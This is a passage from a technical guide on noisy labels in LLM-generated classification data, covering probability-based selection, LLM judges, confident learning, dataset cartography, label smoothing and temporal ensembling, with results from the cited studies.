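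Copying probably explains part of the gain on MNLI. For tasks with sentence pairs, CTRL always generated the most likely next token, and for entailment the settings also made it more likely to reuse words from the first sentence. A continuation that repeats half of the first sentence is easy to predict, so it gets a high score, and it is also a correct entailment. When the generator adds new content, as it did with the list of actors, the score tends to be lower and the label is more often wrong.

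### Probable texts and correct labels

Meng and colleagues made two exceptions to the ranking. For MNLI's "neutral" class, they found that choosing examples at random worked better than taking the top-ranked ones. A neutral sentence can be about almost anything, and they suspected that the most probable continuations covered too little of that range. For CoLA, they took the grammatical sentences from the top of the ranking and the ungrammatical ones from the bottom. An ungrammatical sentence is improbable almost by definition, so choosing the most probable examples would have selected the wrong sentences.

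The score $r$ measures how predictable a text is after the prompt. A high score tends to accompany a correct label for entailment, has little relation to label correctness for neutral pairs, and tends to accompany a wrong label for ungrammatical sentences. FewGen's "cop-out" example, a film review in which only the last word reveals the sentiment, shows why the relationship is weak. Suppose the review has ten tokens, and "cop-out" has a probability of 0.01 after the negative prompt and 0.001 after the positive one, while all other tokens are equally likely after both. The two values of $r$ then differ by only 0.23, so the review would rank almost as high with the wrong label as with the right one.

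Comparing the prompts directly would use this information better. If all labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid w_y)}{\sum_k p(x \mid w_k)}$$

which is 0.91 for "negative" in the example. FewGen used a ratio of this kind, token by token, to tune its generator, but neither experiment used one to select texts. It might not have worked well with CTRL, which got only 38.5 per cent of MNLI pairs right when Meng and colleagues prompted it to classify them directly. With a stronger generator it seems worth trying.

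Newer evidence on ranking by probability is less favourable. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested perplexity, which is $e^{-r}$, for choosing examples within a method that aims to cover the whole range of the data. Choosing by perplexity was not noticeably better than choosing at random, and it did harm when only a small share of the data was kept. The experiments used question sets such as CommonsenseQA, which people wrote and checked, so there were fewer wrong labels to remove.

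### How many texts to keep

Meng and colleagues also varied the number of selected texts for MNLI and SST-2. With 100 texts, results differed widely between random seeds. More texts raised accuracy and made it more stable, but at 10,000 it dipped slightly. They attribute the dip to the inclusion of lower-ranked texts, which are more likely to have wrong labels. For MNLI, 10,000 texts would be the top 13 per cent of the pool instead of the top 8. Generating more texts and keeping the same percentage should avoid the dip but would require more computing, and they did not test this.

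Someone with a few real examples can instead rank generated texts by their similarity to them. Schindler and Ruz (2026), in *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, converted each text to an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They had Gemini 3 Flash write three times as many texts as they needed and preferred those closest to the real examples of the intended class. Compared with SMOTE, an older technique that creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones, using all the candidates gained 2.22 points and using the best half gained 2.74.

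Selection therefore added only half a point, compared with 4.3 points in SuperGen. The classifiers and baselines differ too much for a strict comparison, but selection should help less if current generators make fewer errors. Selecting by distance also stopped helping when there were many classes. With 77 kinds of banking query, the method scored 1 point below SMOTE, probably because the classes are too close together for distance to separate them.

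### Agreement with a language-model judge

The simplest way to check labels is to have a separate language model classify each text, then remove the examples where its answer differs from the given label. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a more careful method for messages labelled safe or unsafe. Several language models vote, and the method removes a message if the majority contradicts its label with confidence above a threshold. It also removes any message labelled unsafe that the models fail to recognise as unsafe, whatever their confidence. This keeps harmless messages out of the "unsafe" class, but it also removes attacks that are too subtle for the models to recognise.

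Requiring more judges to agree leaves fewer texts. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), one judge accepted 16,147 generated sentence pairs for SNLI, a task like MNLI. Two judges agreed on 9,312 and three on 6,438. Accuracy rose from 91.0 per cent with one judge to 91.5 with two and 92.1 with three, even though the last set was 60 per cent smaller than the first. The paper reports accuracy on "the remaining items". If that means the judges also filtered the test items, part of the rise comes from removing difficult ones.

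The labelling model's uncertainty can also guide selection. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* considers ranking labels by the entropy of the model's prediction, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is low when the model strongly favours one label, and dropping the most uncertain ones. A second approach is to query the model several times with different examples in the prompt and check whether its answers agree. Neither method catches a mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

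### Confident learning

Confident learning checks noisy labels using classifiers trained on the same data, so it needs no outside judge. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, split the training set into four parts, train on three and predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. This prevents a model from repeating a wrong label that it has memorised.

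The next step is to decide which disagreements count. For each label $j$, the method takes the examples whose given label is $j$ and averages the probability that the models assign to $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}_j(x)$$

An example probably belongs to class $j$ if its predicted probability $\hat{p}_j(x)$ is at least the threshold $t_j$. If it meets the threshold for several classes, the method chooses the most probable one. If this class differs from the given label, the method flags the example as mislabeled.

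Suppose the average is 0.9 for "positive" and 0.7 for "negative", because the models are generally more confident about positive reviews. A review labelled positive that gets 0.75 for "negative" is above the negative threshold, so the method flags it. A review labelled negative that gets 0.75 for "positive" is below the positive threshold, so it stays. Taking the most probable class would have flagged both. The thresholds correct for a model that is overconfident about one class. An example that passes none of them isn't counted towards any class. Counting the flagged examples for each pair of labels also shows which classes the data confuses. In the photograph collection ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles were labelled with the broader class "projectile".

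Northcutt and colleagues proved that confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others, even with somewhat inaccurate predictions, provided that each label is more likely to be given to examples of its own class than to those of any other. The proof also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class and not on the individual example. Generated data breaks this assumption. A systematic error, such as CTRL's with bare lists, appears in all four parts of the data, so each model learns the wrong rule from three parts and its predictions then match the wrong labels in the fourth. Confident learning can find isolated errors in generated data, but a judge trained on other data is the better choice for systematic ones.

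### Dataset cartography

Dataset cartography trains a single model and watches how it learns each example. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability of the given label after each of $E$ passes through the data and compute its mean and standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p^{(e)}(y \mid x), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p^{(e)}(y \mid x) - \mu\right)^2}$$

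The confidence is $\mu$ and the variability is $\sigma$. Most examples have high confidence and low variability, which means the model learns them easily. Those with high variability are ambiguous to the model. Examples with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn and are the candidates for wrong labels. The method depends on early learning, because a model that eventually memorises a wrong label still gives it low probabilities in the first passes. SuperGen's filter during training uses a similar average of past predictions.

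To test this, the researchers flipped 1 per cent of the labels in WinoGrande, where a model must decide which of two nouns fits a blank, and trained a simple detector on the confidence scores. It separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly, but the test was easy because they had flipped only labels that the model found easy to learn. They then applied the detector to the original labels and checked a sample by hand. Of the flagged examples, 67 per cent were mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13 per cent of the others. For SNLI the figures were 76 and 4 per cent. About a third of the flagged examples in WinoGrande and a quarter in SNLI were therefore difficult but had clear, correct labels.

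### A detector built from two adapters

Methods that judge examples by a model's training loss can reinforce their own mistakes, since a poor first selection produces a worse model, which then makes the next selection. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, avoid this loop by training the detector of wrong labels separately from the final classifier. Their method, Delora, trains two low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen language model, on the same data. A penalty on changes to the "clean" adapter grows during training, so this adapter learns mainly early, when the model picks up correct labels. The penalty on the "noisy" adapter shrinks, so it learns mainly later, when the model memorises wrong ones. Delora keeps an example if its cross-entropy loss is lower under the clean adapter than under the noisy one. The noisy adapter's loss is thus a separate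 threshold for each text, and nobody has to set one by hand.

With 40 per cent of the SST-2 labels flipped at random, 99.95 per cent of the examples that Delora kept had correct labels, and it kept 86 per cent of the correctly labelled examples. When GPT-4o was asked directly whether each label was right, the labels were correct for 79 per cent of the examples kept. The common rule of keeping examples with a small loss gave 60 per cent, no better than keeping examples at random. With instance-dependent noise at the same rate, 96 per cent of the examples that Delora kept had correct labels.

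These results also depend on GPT-4o, because Delora trains its detector on examples where GPT-4o agrees with the given label and on copies with deliberately wrong labels. On a question-sorting task with 40 per cent random noise, the final classifier scored 97.6 per cent. Without this part of the detector's training it scored 92.0, close to the 90.2 of a model with no protection against noise. Removing the penalties on the adapters lowered the score just as much. Yuan and colleagues added the noise to human-labelled texts, so it is still unknown how well the method handles a generator's own errors.

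Their results also show that filtering is the wrong remedy when the judge is more accurate than the classifier being trained. On SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, GPT-4o classified 70.5 per cent of the test reviews correctly, while their Llama classifier reached 58.1 per cent after training on clean labels. A judge that accurate could relabel the doubtful texts, and Delora does have GPT-4o relabel the examples it rejects.

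### Comparing a filter with random removal

Filtering changes both the share of wrong labels and the size of the training set. To separate the two effects, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, compared filtering with removing the same number of examples at random. They fine-tuned a Russian BERT model on three human-labelled datasets. The table gives macro F1 (the average of the per-class F1 scores), multiplied by 100.

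| Collection (training examples) | Method | Removed | All data | After filtering | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts (49,123) | Confident learning | 3.8% | 93.53 | 93.20 | 93.25 |
| | Cartography | 9.3% | 93.53 | 92.60 | 92.37 |
| RuCoLA, acceptable sentences (8,524) | Confident learning | 18.4% | 66.35 | 62.62 | 60.96 |
| | Cartography | 14.5% | 66.35 | 64.38 | 62.97 |
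| TERRa, entailment (2,337) | Confident learning | 35.5% | 64.44 | 65.78 | 52.30 |
| | Cartography | 11.0% | 64.44 | 64.41 | 58.51 |

Filtering beat random removal in five of the six comparisons. According to the paper's text it did so in all six, but confident learning did slightly worse than random removal on the forum posts. The filters evidently found examples that were less useful than average. Yet keeping all the examples worked better than filtering in every case except confident learning on TERRa, so most of the removed examples were probably still useful.

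Even the gain on TERRa is doubtful, because 1.3 points on a test set of roughly 290 pairs is only about four pairs. The advantage over random removal is much larger, but mainly because the control fell to 52.30, barely above guessing. Shevchenko and Bruches trained each model only once, and a small model trained on 1,508 examples sometimes fails to learn. Repeating the random removal with several seeds would show whether that happened here.

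On RuCoLA, the smaller "unacceptable" class accounted for 82 per cent of the examples that confident learning removed and 94 per cent of those that cartography removed. Some of these labels may be wrong, as linguistic acceptability is partly a matter of opinion. But a model that has seen few unacceptable sentences will also assign low probability to correct "unacceptable" labels, and removing those examples increases the class imbalance.

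### The loss of hard and varied examples

Filtering for high model confidence tends to discard the examples that are hard for the model. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained classifiers on different thirds of WinoGrande. Accuracy was 69.4 per cent with the highest-confidence third, 73.3 with a random third and 78.7 with the most ambiguous third, compared with 79.7 with the full set. Easy examples were still useful, because training failed on the most ambiguous 17 per cent alone but worked when a tenth of these were replaced with easy examples.

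WinoGrande has few wrong labels, so its difficult examples are mostly worth learning from. In generated data, many examples are difficult because their labels are wrong, and *Less is More* (2025) warns that methods favouring hard examples are prone to labelling errors. Low model confidence doesn't show whether an example is mislabelled or correctly labelled but hard. A sensible compromise is to reserve expensive checks, by a strong judge or a person, for the low-confidence texts and keep those whose labels are confirmed.

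Filters also reduce the variety of the data. *FaithLens* (2025), which trains a detector of unsupported claims, notes that filtering for correct labels can leave a set concentrated on particular tasks and kinds of error, so it adds a clustering step to preserve variety. In *SPARQ* (2025), a study of generated reasoning problems, selecting for quality helped on problems like those in training, while selecting for diversity helped on unfamiliar ones. Schindler and Ruz found that their strictest filter, which required texts to pass two similarity tests, kept little besides near-copies of the real examples. When they used it to find names in text, it rejected every candidate in six of nine settings.

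Selecting too strictly for diversity can also harm training. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes a filter that rejects generated texts too similar to earlier ones. For educational topics, it left only 197 training examples, too few for the classifier to learn from. Raising the permitted similarity from 0.85 to 0.90 solved the problem.

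## Label smoothing: training on softened labels

No selection method catches every wrong label, so some always reach training. Label smoothing limits their effect by changing the target in the loss. It takes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the target probability away from the given label $y$ and spreads it evenly over all $K$ labels:

$$q_j = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[j=y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

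Here $\mathbb{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the given label and 0 for the others. SuperGen and FewGen both used $\varepsilon = 0.15$. With three labels, the target is $0.85 + 0.15/3 = 0.90$ for the given label and 0.05 for each of the others. With two labels, the targets are 0.925 and 0.075.

Label smoothing comes from image classification, where it was meant to keep the network from becoming overconfident, not to deal with wrong labels. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) traces it to a 2016 network, where it reduced the error rate on ImageNet from 23.1 to 22.8 per cent.

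### What smoothing does to a mislabelled text

Suppose a generated sentence pair is neutral but is labeled "entailment". The classifier gives entailment a probability of 0.2, neutral 0.7 and contradiction 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the target, and training raises a score when its slope is negative.

| | Entailment (given label) | Neutral (true class) | Contradiction |
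|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Slope with a one-hot target | −0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Slope with a smoothed target | −0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Smoothing only reduces the pull towards the wrong label from 0.8 to 0.7, and it reduces the pull towards a correct label by the same amount. If the same pair had the correct label "neutral", the pull towards it would fall from 0.3 to 0.2. The pull towards the wrong label would then be 3.5 times as strong as the pull towards the correct one, up from 2.7 times without smoothing. Any benefit smoothing has against wrong labels therefore doesn't come from weakening them relative to correct ones.

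The larger effect is to limit the classifier's confidence. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so once the classifier gives the given label a probability of 0.90, further training on that text stops raising it. With a one-hot target, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the given label's score and each of the other two widens. A probability of 0.90 requires a gap of about 2.9, and 0.99 requires about 5.3. The classifier can still memorise a wrong label under smoothing, since 0.90 is easily the highest of the three probabilities, but becoming more confident in that label would not lower the loss.

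### Why adding noise could help against noise

Smoothing is equivalent to adding label noise, so it is odd that it helps with such noise at all. If we replace each given label, with probability $\varepsilon$, by one drawn at random from all $K$ labels, the average target is exactly the smoothed target. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss is also the same. With three labels and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, smoothing is equivalent to making 10 per cent of the correct labels wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 film reviews with 20 per cent wrong labels, a classifier that could only learn general rules settled at a probability of 0.8 for the true class. With smoothing it would settle at 0.755, as if 24.5 per cent of the labels were wrong.

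Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, sharpened the puzzle by comparing smoothing with loss correction, a family of methods designed for noisy labels. Loss correction requires an estimate of how often each class receives each label. One version, backward correction, uses the inverse of that table to build the target. For two classes with 20 per cent symmetric noise, the target is 1.33 for the given label and −0.33 for the other. Among reviews of one true class, 80 per cent have the right label and 20 per cent the wrong one, so the average target for the true class is

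$$0.8 \times 1.33 + 0.2 \times (-0.33) = 1$$

which is what clean labels would have given. Smoothing adds a share of the loss for every label to the loss for the given one, whereas backward correction subtracts it. On paper, then, smoothing moves the target in the wrong direction.

Label smoothing still improved accuracy when Lukasik and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the training labels in three photograph collections with random ones and tested the networks on clean labels. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, accuracy rose from 57.1 to 60.7 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. These figures are means of five runs, with spreads well below the gains. On ImageNet the best setting, 0.2, added only 0.7 points, and 0.6 was slightly worse than no smoothing. Backward correction at a strength of 0.1 lowered accuracy on both CIFAR collections. Forward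 correction, which applies the error table to the predictions instead of the labels, did better than smoothing on ImageNet (up to 73.4 per cent, against 71.6) and on CIFAR-100, but worse on CIFAR-10 at this strength.

The researchers also checked how the CIFAR-100 network classified the mislabelled training photographs. Without smoothing, it assigned 39.9 per cent of them to their true class and 17.9 per cent to the wrong class given by their label. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the figures were 53.0 and 8.3 per cent. Smoothing therefore reduced memorisation of the wrong labels, and it also moved some photographs from a third class to the right one.

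Lukasik and colleagues explain this as regularisation, meaning a penalty that keeps a model simple. The smoothed loss is proportional to

$$\ell(y) + \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)K}\sum_{j}\ell(j)$$

where $\ell(j)$ is the ordinary loss if the label were $j$. The second term doesn't depend on the given label, so a wrong label cannot corrupt it. It is smallest when all scores are equal, and for a linear classifier Lukasik and colleagues proved that zero weights minimise it. Smoothing therefore pulls the weights towards zero, much like the standard penalty on large weights. A network that has to keep its weights small has less freedom to fit each odd example separately.

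This also resolves most of the puzzle. Smoothing is equivalent to flipping labels at random only on average, and a classifier memorises individual examples. Random flips would give it more individual errors to memorise, while a smoothed target is the same for every text with a given label and so adds nothing to memorise.

The proof covers linear models only. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (Ko, Yi and Yun, 2022) extends the argument to a deep network with a fixed final layer, showing that smoothing encourages outputs that change little when the input changes slightly. The paper then varies the smoothing strength by example, setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the given label. For the mislabelled sentence pair, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.8. In the ordinary smoothing formula, this makes the target for "entailment" 0.47 and reduces the pull towards it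 from 0.8 to 0.27. A correctly labelled text with a confident prediction is hardly affected. Because single predictions fluctuate, the method uses a moving average of them.

With 40 per cent instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, the full method raised accuracy from 74.1 to 81.4 per cent. It also attaches extra classifiers to the inner layers of the network and combines their predictions, so smoothing accounts for only part of the gain. A correctly labelled but difficult text gets a low probability and therefore a heavily smoothed label. Confidence-based filters have the same weakness.

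### Negative smoothing at high noise rates

Lukasik and colleagues tested accuracy only at a noise rate of 20 per cent. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *To Smooth or Not?*, varied the rate and found that smoothing could do harm when many labels were wrong. They also allowed $\varepsilon$ to be negative. With three labels and $\varepsilon = -0.3$, the target is 1.2 for the given label and −0.1 for each of the others, so lowering the predicted probabilities of the other labels reduces the loss.

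Their argument is that symmetric noise has already smoothed the labels. If a share $e$ of them is wrong, the average label looks like a clean one smoothed with strength $\nu = eK/(K-1)$. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the strength that would work best on clean data. To end up there, one has to add only the difference, or take some smoothing away:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{best}} = \frac{\varepsilon^* - \nu}{1-\nu}$$

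For three labels and $\varepsilon^* = 0.15$, the best smoothing rate is zero when 10 per cent of the labels are wrong and −0.21 when 20 per cent are wrong. With two labels, 20 per cent noise and $\varepsilon^* = 0$, the best rate is −0.67, which gives targets of 1.33 and −0.33, the same as backward correction. Wei and colleagues proved that loss correction is a special case of negative smoothing when there are two classes and the noise is symmetric.

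They tested the formula on AG News, a collection of news texts on four topics, after flipping labels at random. On the clean data, the best setting they tried was no smoothing, so $\varepsilon^*$ is 0. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Smoothing | No flipped labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 87.8 | 87.0 | 85.7 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
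| None | 88.2 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 85.2 | 82.4 |
| Negative, from the formula | 88.2 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 86.4 |

Ordinary smoothing lowered accuracy at every noise rate, by up to 1.8 points. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, negative smoothing recovered more than two thirds of the lost accuracy. The formula requires the true noise rate, which the researchers knew because they had added the noise.

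The two groups' results are more consistent on photographs. With 20 per cent symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, strong positive and strong negative smoothing both reached 88.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.1 without smoothing. With 60 per cent noise, positive smoothing reached 73.2 to 74.2 per cent, plain training 75.3 and negative smoothing 77.4. Wei and colleagues' theory averages over all possible noisy labels and ignores memorisation, which regularisation reduces. This is presumably why positive smoothing still helped at 20 per cent noise, where their formula recommends a negative value.

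Negative smoothing also makes training difficult. As the probability of a label with a negative target approaches zero, the loss falls without limit, which pushes the classifier towards extreme confidence from the first step. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent asymmetric noise, a network trained with $\varepsilon = -0.4$ from the start reached 19.7 per cent accuracy. With the same setting after a warm-up on the ordinary loss, accuracy was 89.6 per cent. The warm-up lets the network learn the general pattern before negative smoothing makes it more confident in what it has learned.

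Wei and colleagues also tested photographs with labelling mistakes made by human annotators, which should resemble a generator's errors more closely than random flips do. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, the best positive smoothing scored 82.8 per cent and the best negative smoothing 83.0, against 77.7 for the ordinary loss. With 100 classes, positive smoothing scored 55.8 per cent and negative smoothing 58.6, against 55.5 for the ordinary loss. The baselines came from a public leaderboard, so differences in training may explain part of the gains. Even with the best setting, smoothing of either sign offers limited protection against heavy noise. In Wei and colleagues' comparison at 60 per cent symmetric noise, the early-learning regulariser of Liu and colleagues, which is related to temporal ensembling, reached 88.9 per cent.

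### Errors from one class to a particular other class

The formula for negative smoothing assumes symmetric noise, and Lukasik and colleagues tested accuracy only under that kind of noise. But a generator's errors fall mostly between neighbouring classes. Smoothing treats all wrong labels alike, so it cannot reverse a tendency to confuse two particular classes.

Suppose a generator labels 25 per cent of positive film reviews "negative" but only 5 per cent of negative ones "positive", and that 60 per cent of a group of similar, lukewarm reviews are truly positive. The share labelled "positive" is $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.47$, so a classifier that learns from this group will call such reviews negative. After smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the average target for "positive" is $0.85 \times 0.47 + 0.075 = 0.4745$, still less than half. Smoothing moves every average towards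 an even split but never past it, and negative smoothing moves it further away, so neither changes which label has the larger average. For the same reason, neither can help when most texts of some kind have the same wrong label, such as CTRL's neutral additions to bare lists, which are labelled "entailment".

Wei and colleagues showed that when two classes have different error rates, even the best $\varepsilon$ leaves a bias that grows with the difference between the rates. The classifier becomes too confident about the class with fewer errors and not confident enough about the other.

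Smoothing can still help with asymmetric noise by regularising the model. In a simple example with two well-separated clusters of points, Lukasik and colleagues gave 5 per cent of one cluster the wrong label. The errors pulled the dividing line towards that cluster, and either smoothing or an ordinary penalty on large weights moved it back. But those clusters were so far apart that many different lines separate them perfectly, whereas in the lukewarm reviews the classes overlap and a simpler model learns the same wrong majority. When Wei and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels to one particular other class, positive smoothing raised accuracy from 88.3 to 90.5 per cent and did better than negative smoothing. At 30 per cent, the best positive and negative settings were within half a point of each other.

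### Removing smoothing from SuperGen and FewGen

Both generated-data experiments include an ablation without label smoothing. The table gives the scores that Meng and colleagues report for SuperGen and FewGen. The MNLI scores are for the first of its two test sets, while the averages use both.

| Task | SuperGen | SuperGen without smoothing | FewGen | FewGen without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
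| MNLI | 72.3 | 70.7 | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| QQP | 66.1 | 65.1 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| QNLI | 73.3 | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| SST-2 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 93.1 | 92.7 |
| CoLA | 32.7 | 9.5 | 40.0 | 39.3 |
| RTE | 65.3 | 64.8 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| MRPC | 82.2 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 81.3 |
| Average | 69.4 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 72.3 |

Removing label smoothing from SuperGen lowers the average score by 4.2 points, about as much as removing text selection does, but CoLA alone accounts for 3.3 of those points. On the other six tasks the average drop is about 1 point, and the MRPC score rises slightly without smoothing.

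Wrong labels are probably not the main cause of the collapse on CoLA, which is far larger than the spread between seeds. Many of the ungrammatical sentences that SuperGen sampled at high temperatures are close to random strings of words, so they are correctly labelled "ungrammatical", but real CoLA sentences contain much subtler mistakes. Without smoothing to limit its confidence, the classifier can become almost certain that anything better than a random string is acceptable, which is of little use on the real test. CoLA was also the only task on which SuperGen didn't filter examples during training, so it had one less safeguard. If this explanation is right, smoothing protected the classifier more from unrealistic examples than from mislabelled ones.

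Removing label smoothing lowers FewGen's score by only 0.5 points, and scores on QNLI and MRPC rise slightly. FewGen's labels were noisiest on QNLI, where the judge model rated about 40 per cent of them wrong, but smoothing didn't help there. Most of these differences are smaller than the spread in scores between draws of the real examples.

However, the FewGen ablation probably understates the effect of smoothing. It removed smoothing only from the later training on generated data. Meng and colleagues had already trained the classifier on the real examples with smoothed labels, again with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, and found this beneficial. That earlier smoothing, together with the real examples themselves, may be why CoLA didn't collapse a second time. Both experiments also kept temporal ensembling, which also discourages sudden certainty about a label, so removing only smoothing may not show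 its full effect.

### Smoothing and calibration

Many applications use the classifier's probability as well as its answer. A moderation system might block messages that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a person. These thresholds only work if the classifier is calibrated, so that, for example, predictions with a probability of 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

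Label smoothing improves calibration considerably when no label noise is added. Müller and colleagues found that an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 cut the calibration error of a CIFAR-100 network from 0.150 to 0.024. On ImageNet, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 cut it from 0.071 to 0.035, and a translation model improved from 0.056 to 0.019. Temperature scaling did slightly better in all three cases, with errors of 0.021, 0.022 and 0.018. This method divides all the scores of a trained classifier by one number, chosen on labelled examples, and never changes which label scores highest.

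Label noise removes most of smoothing's calibration benefit. In Lukasik and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100 with 20 per cent label noise, the calibration error was 0.111 without smoothing, 0.108 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.156 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Wrong labels already lower a classifier's confidence when it doesn't memorise them, as in the film-review example, and smoothing lowers it further. Fitting a temperature on a few held-out real examples after training corrects both overconfidence and underconfidence.

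Smoothing can also do harm if the classifier's probabilities later serve as training targets for a smaller model. It pushes the scores of all the wrong labels towards the same value, so the probabilities no longer show that a text labelled "entailment" is closer to "neutral" than to "contradiction". Müller and colleagues trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and a smaller one to imitate it. Smoothing lowered the larger network's error from 0.67 to 0.59 per cent but raised the smaller one's from 0.74 to 0.91. Lukasik and colleagues found that, with noisy labels, smoothing the first network instead improved the second by 0.5 to 9 points. The first network memorised less noise, which evidently mattered more than the lost detail.

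### Choosing ε

It seems natural to match $\varepsilon$ to the noise rate, and Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, give a derivation that supports this. They consider a classifier that fits every given label as far as its target allows. Let $a$ be the share of correct labels and $p$ the target for the given label. On the same examples with clean labels, the expected loss for two classes is

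$$-a\log p - (1-a)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = a$. If 15 per cent of the labels are wrong, the target for the given label should be 0.85, which means an $\varepsilon$ of 0.30 with two labels and 0.225 with three. Conversely, the 0.15 of SuperGen and FewGen suits error rates of 7.5 and 10 per cent. By this rule it was about right for FewGen's film reviews and much too low for its MNLI data, where the judge model rejected 28 per cent of the labels.

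The formula of Wei and colleagues gives less smoothing as noise increases, the opposite of this rule. The two start from different assumptions about the classifier. Chen and colleagues assume that it memorises every training label, so it repeats the wrong ones whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Smoothing then makes its mistakes less confident, which lowers the loss, but doesn't change its answers on those examples. Wei and colleagues assume that the classifier learns only averages and that label errors are symmetric. A classifier fine-tuned for a few passes on generated text lies somewhere between these extremes, and its label errors aren't symmetric, so neither formula should determine $\varepsilon$.

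Chen and colleagues also worked out the best target when the test labels contain independent errors at the same rate as the training labels. It falls to $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, or 0.745 for 15 per cent errors, which means an $\varepsilon$ of 0.51 instead of 0.30. Tuning $\varepsilon$ on held-out generated data will therefore tend to produce too much smoothing, so it should be tuned on real examples.

A value between 0.1 and 0.15 is a reasonable default when there are no real examples to tune on. It requires no extra computing, it improved SuperGen by about a point on most tasks, and it may prevent a collapse like the one on CoLA. The AG News results are a reason not to expect more, and to try training without smoothing if there are enough real examples to compare the two. Larger values risk underconfident predictions and can cap confidence below the filter threshold, the probability an example needs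 to stay in training. Negative smoothing makes sense only after a warm-up and when a hand-checked sample shows that errors are frequent and spread evenly over the classes, which is unusual for generated text. If a third of the sample's labels are wrong, a better prompt or a stronger judge will probably help more than any value of $\varepsilon$.

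## Temporal ensembling: training towards the average of past predictions

Unlike label smoothing, which gives every text with the same label the same target, temporal ensembling gives each text its own target, based partly on the classifier's earlier predictions for that text. Early predictions for a mislabelled text are often right, so keeping later predictions close to them should make the wrong label harder to memorise.

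Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, developed the method for datasets in which only a few images have labels. The network should classify an image the same way each time, even if the image has no label. They shifted or flipped the images at random and used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, so the predictions for an image varied. They averaged these predictions over earlier passes through the data and penalised the squared difference between the current prediction and the average. With labels for 500 of 73,257 photographs of house numbers, the penalty cut the error rate from 31.6 to 5.1 per cent.

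Laine and Aila also gave random labels to part of the house-number dataset. Accuracy hardly fell when half of the labels were random, and it stayed above 90 per cent when 80 per cent were. At 80 per cent, about 28 per cent of each digit's images still had the right label, while each wrong label appeared on about 8 per cent. According to Laine and Aila, the penalty makes the network treat similar images alike, so it gives each group of similar images the group's most common label.

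Meng and colleagues brought the method to generated text in SuperGen. They expected a classifier to work better on real text early in training, before it had fitted the peculiarities of the generated texts. They also expected the average to smooth out fluctuations caused by wrong labels. In FewGen, the penalty was also meant to preserve what the classifier had learned from the real examples.

The results with random labels on photographs are only indirect evidence of how well temporal ensembling works on generated text. Laine and Aila wrote that their method relies heavily on dropout and on altering the input in varied ways, but the training procedures for SuperGen and FewGen do not alter the texts.

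### Computing the averaged prediction

For each text, SuperGen stores a running total $\hat{z}$ with one number per label, starting at zero. Every 100 training steps it adds the classifier's current prediction $p$ and corrects the result:

$$\hat{z} \leftarrow \gamma\hat{z} + (1-\gamma)\,p, \qquad \bar{z} = \frac{\hat{z}}{1-\gamma^t}$$

The momentum $\gamma$ determines how slowly old predictions lose weight, and $t$ counts the updates. SuperGen used $\gamma = 0.8$. After the first update, $\hat{z}$ is $0.2\,p_1$, which is too small to be a set of probabilities because it still consists mostly of the initial zero. Dividing by $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ gives $\bar{z} = p_1$. After the second update,

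$$\hat{z} = 0.16\,p_1 + 0.2\,p_2, \qquad \bar{z} = \frac{0.16\,p_1 + 0.2\,p_2}{0.36} \approx 0.44\,p_1 + 0.56\,p_2$$

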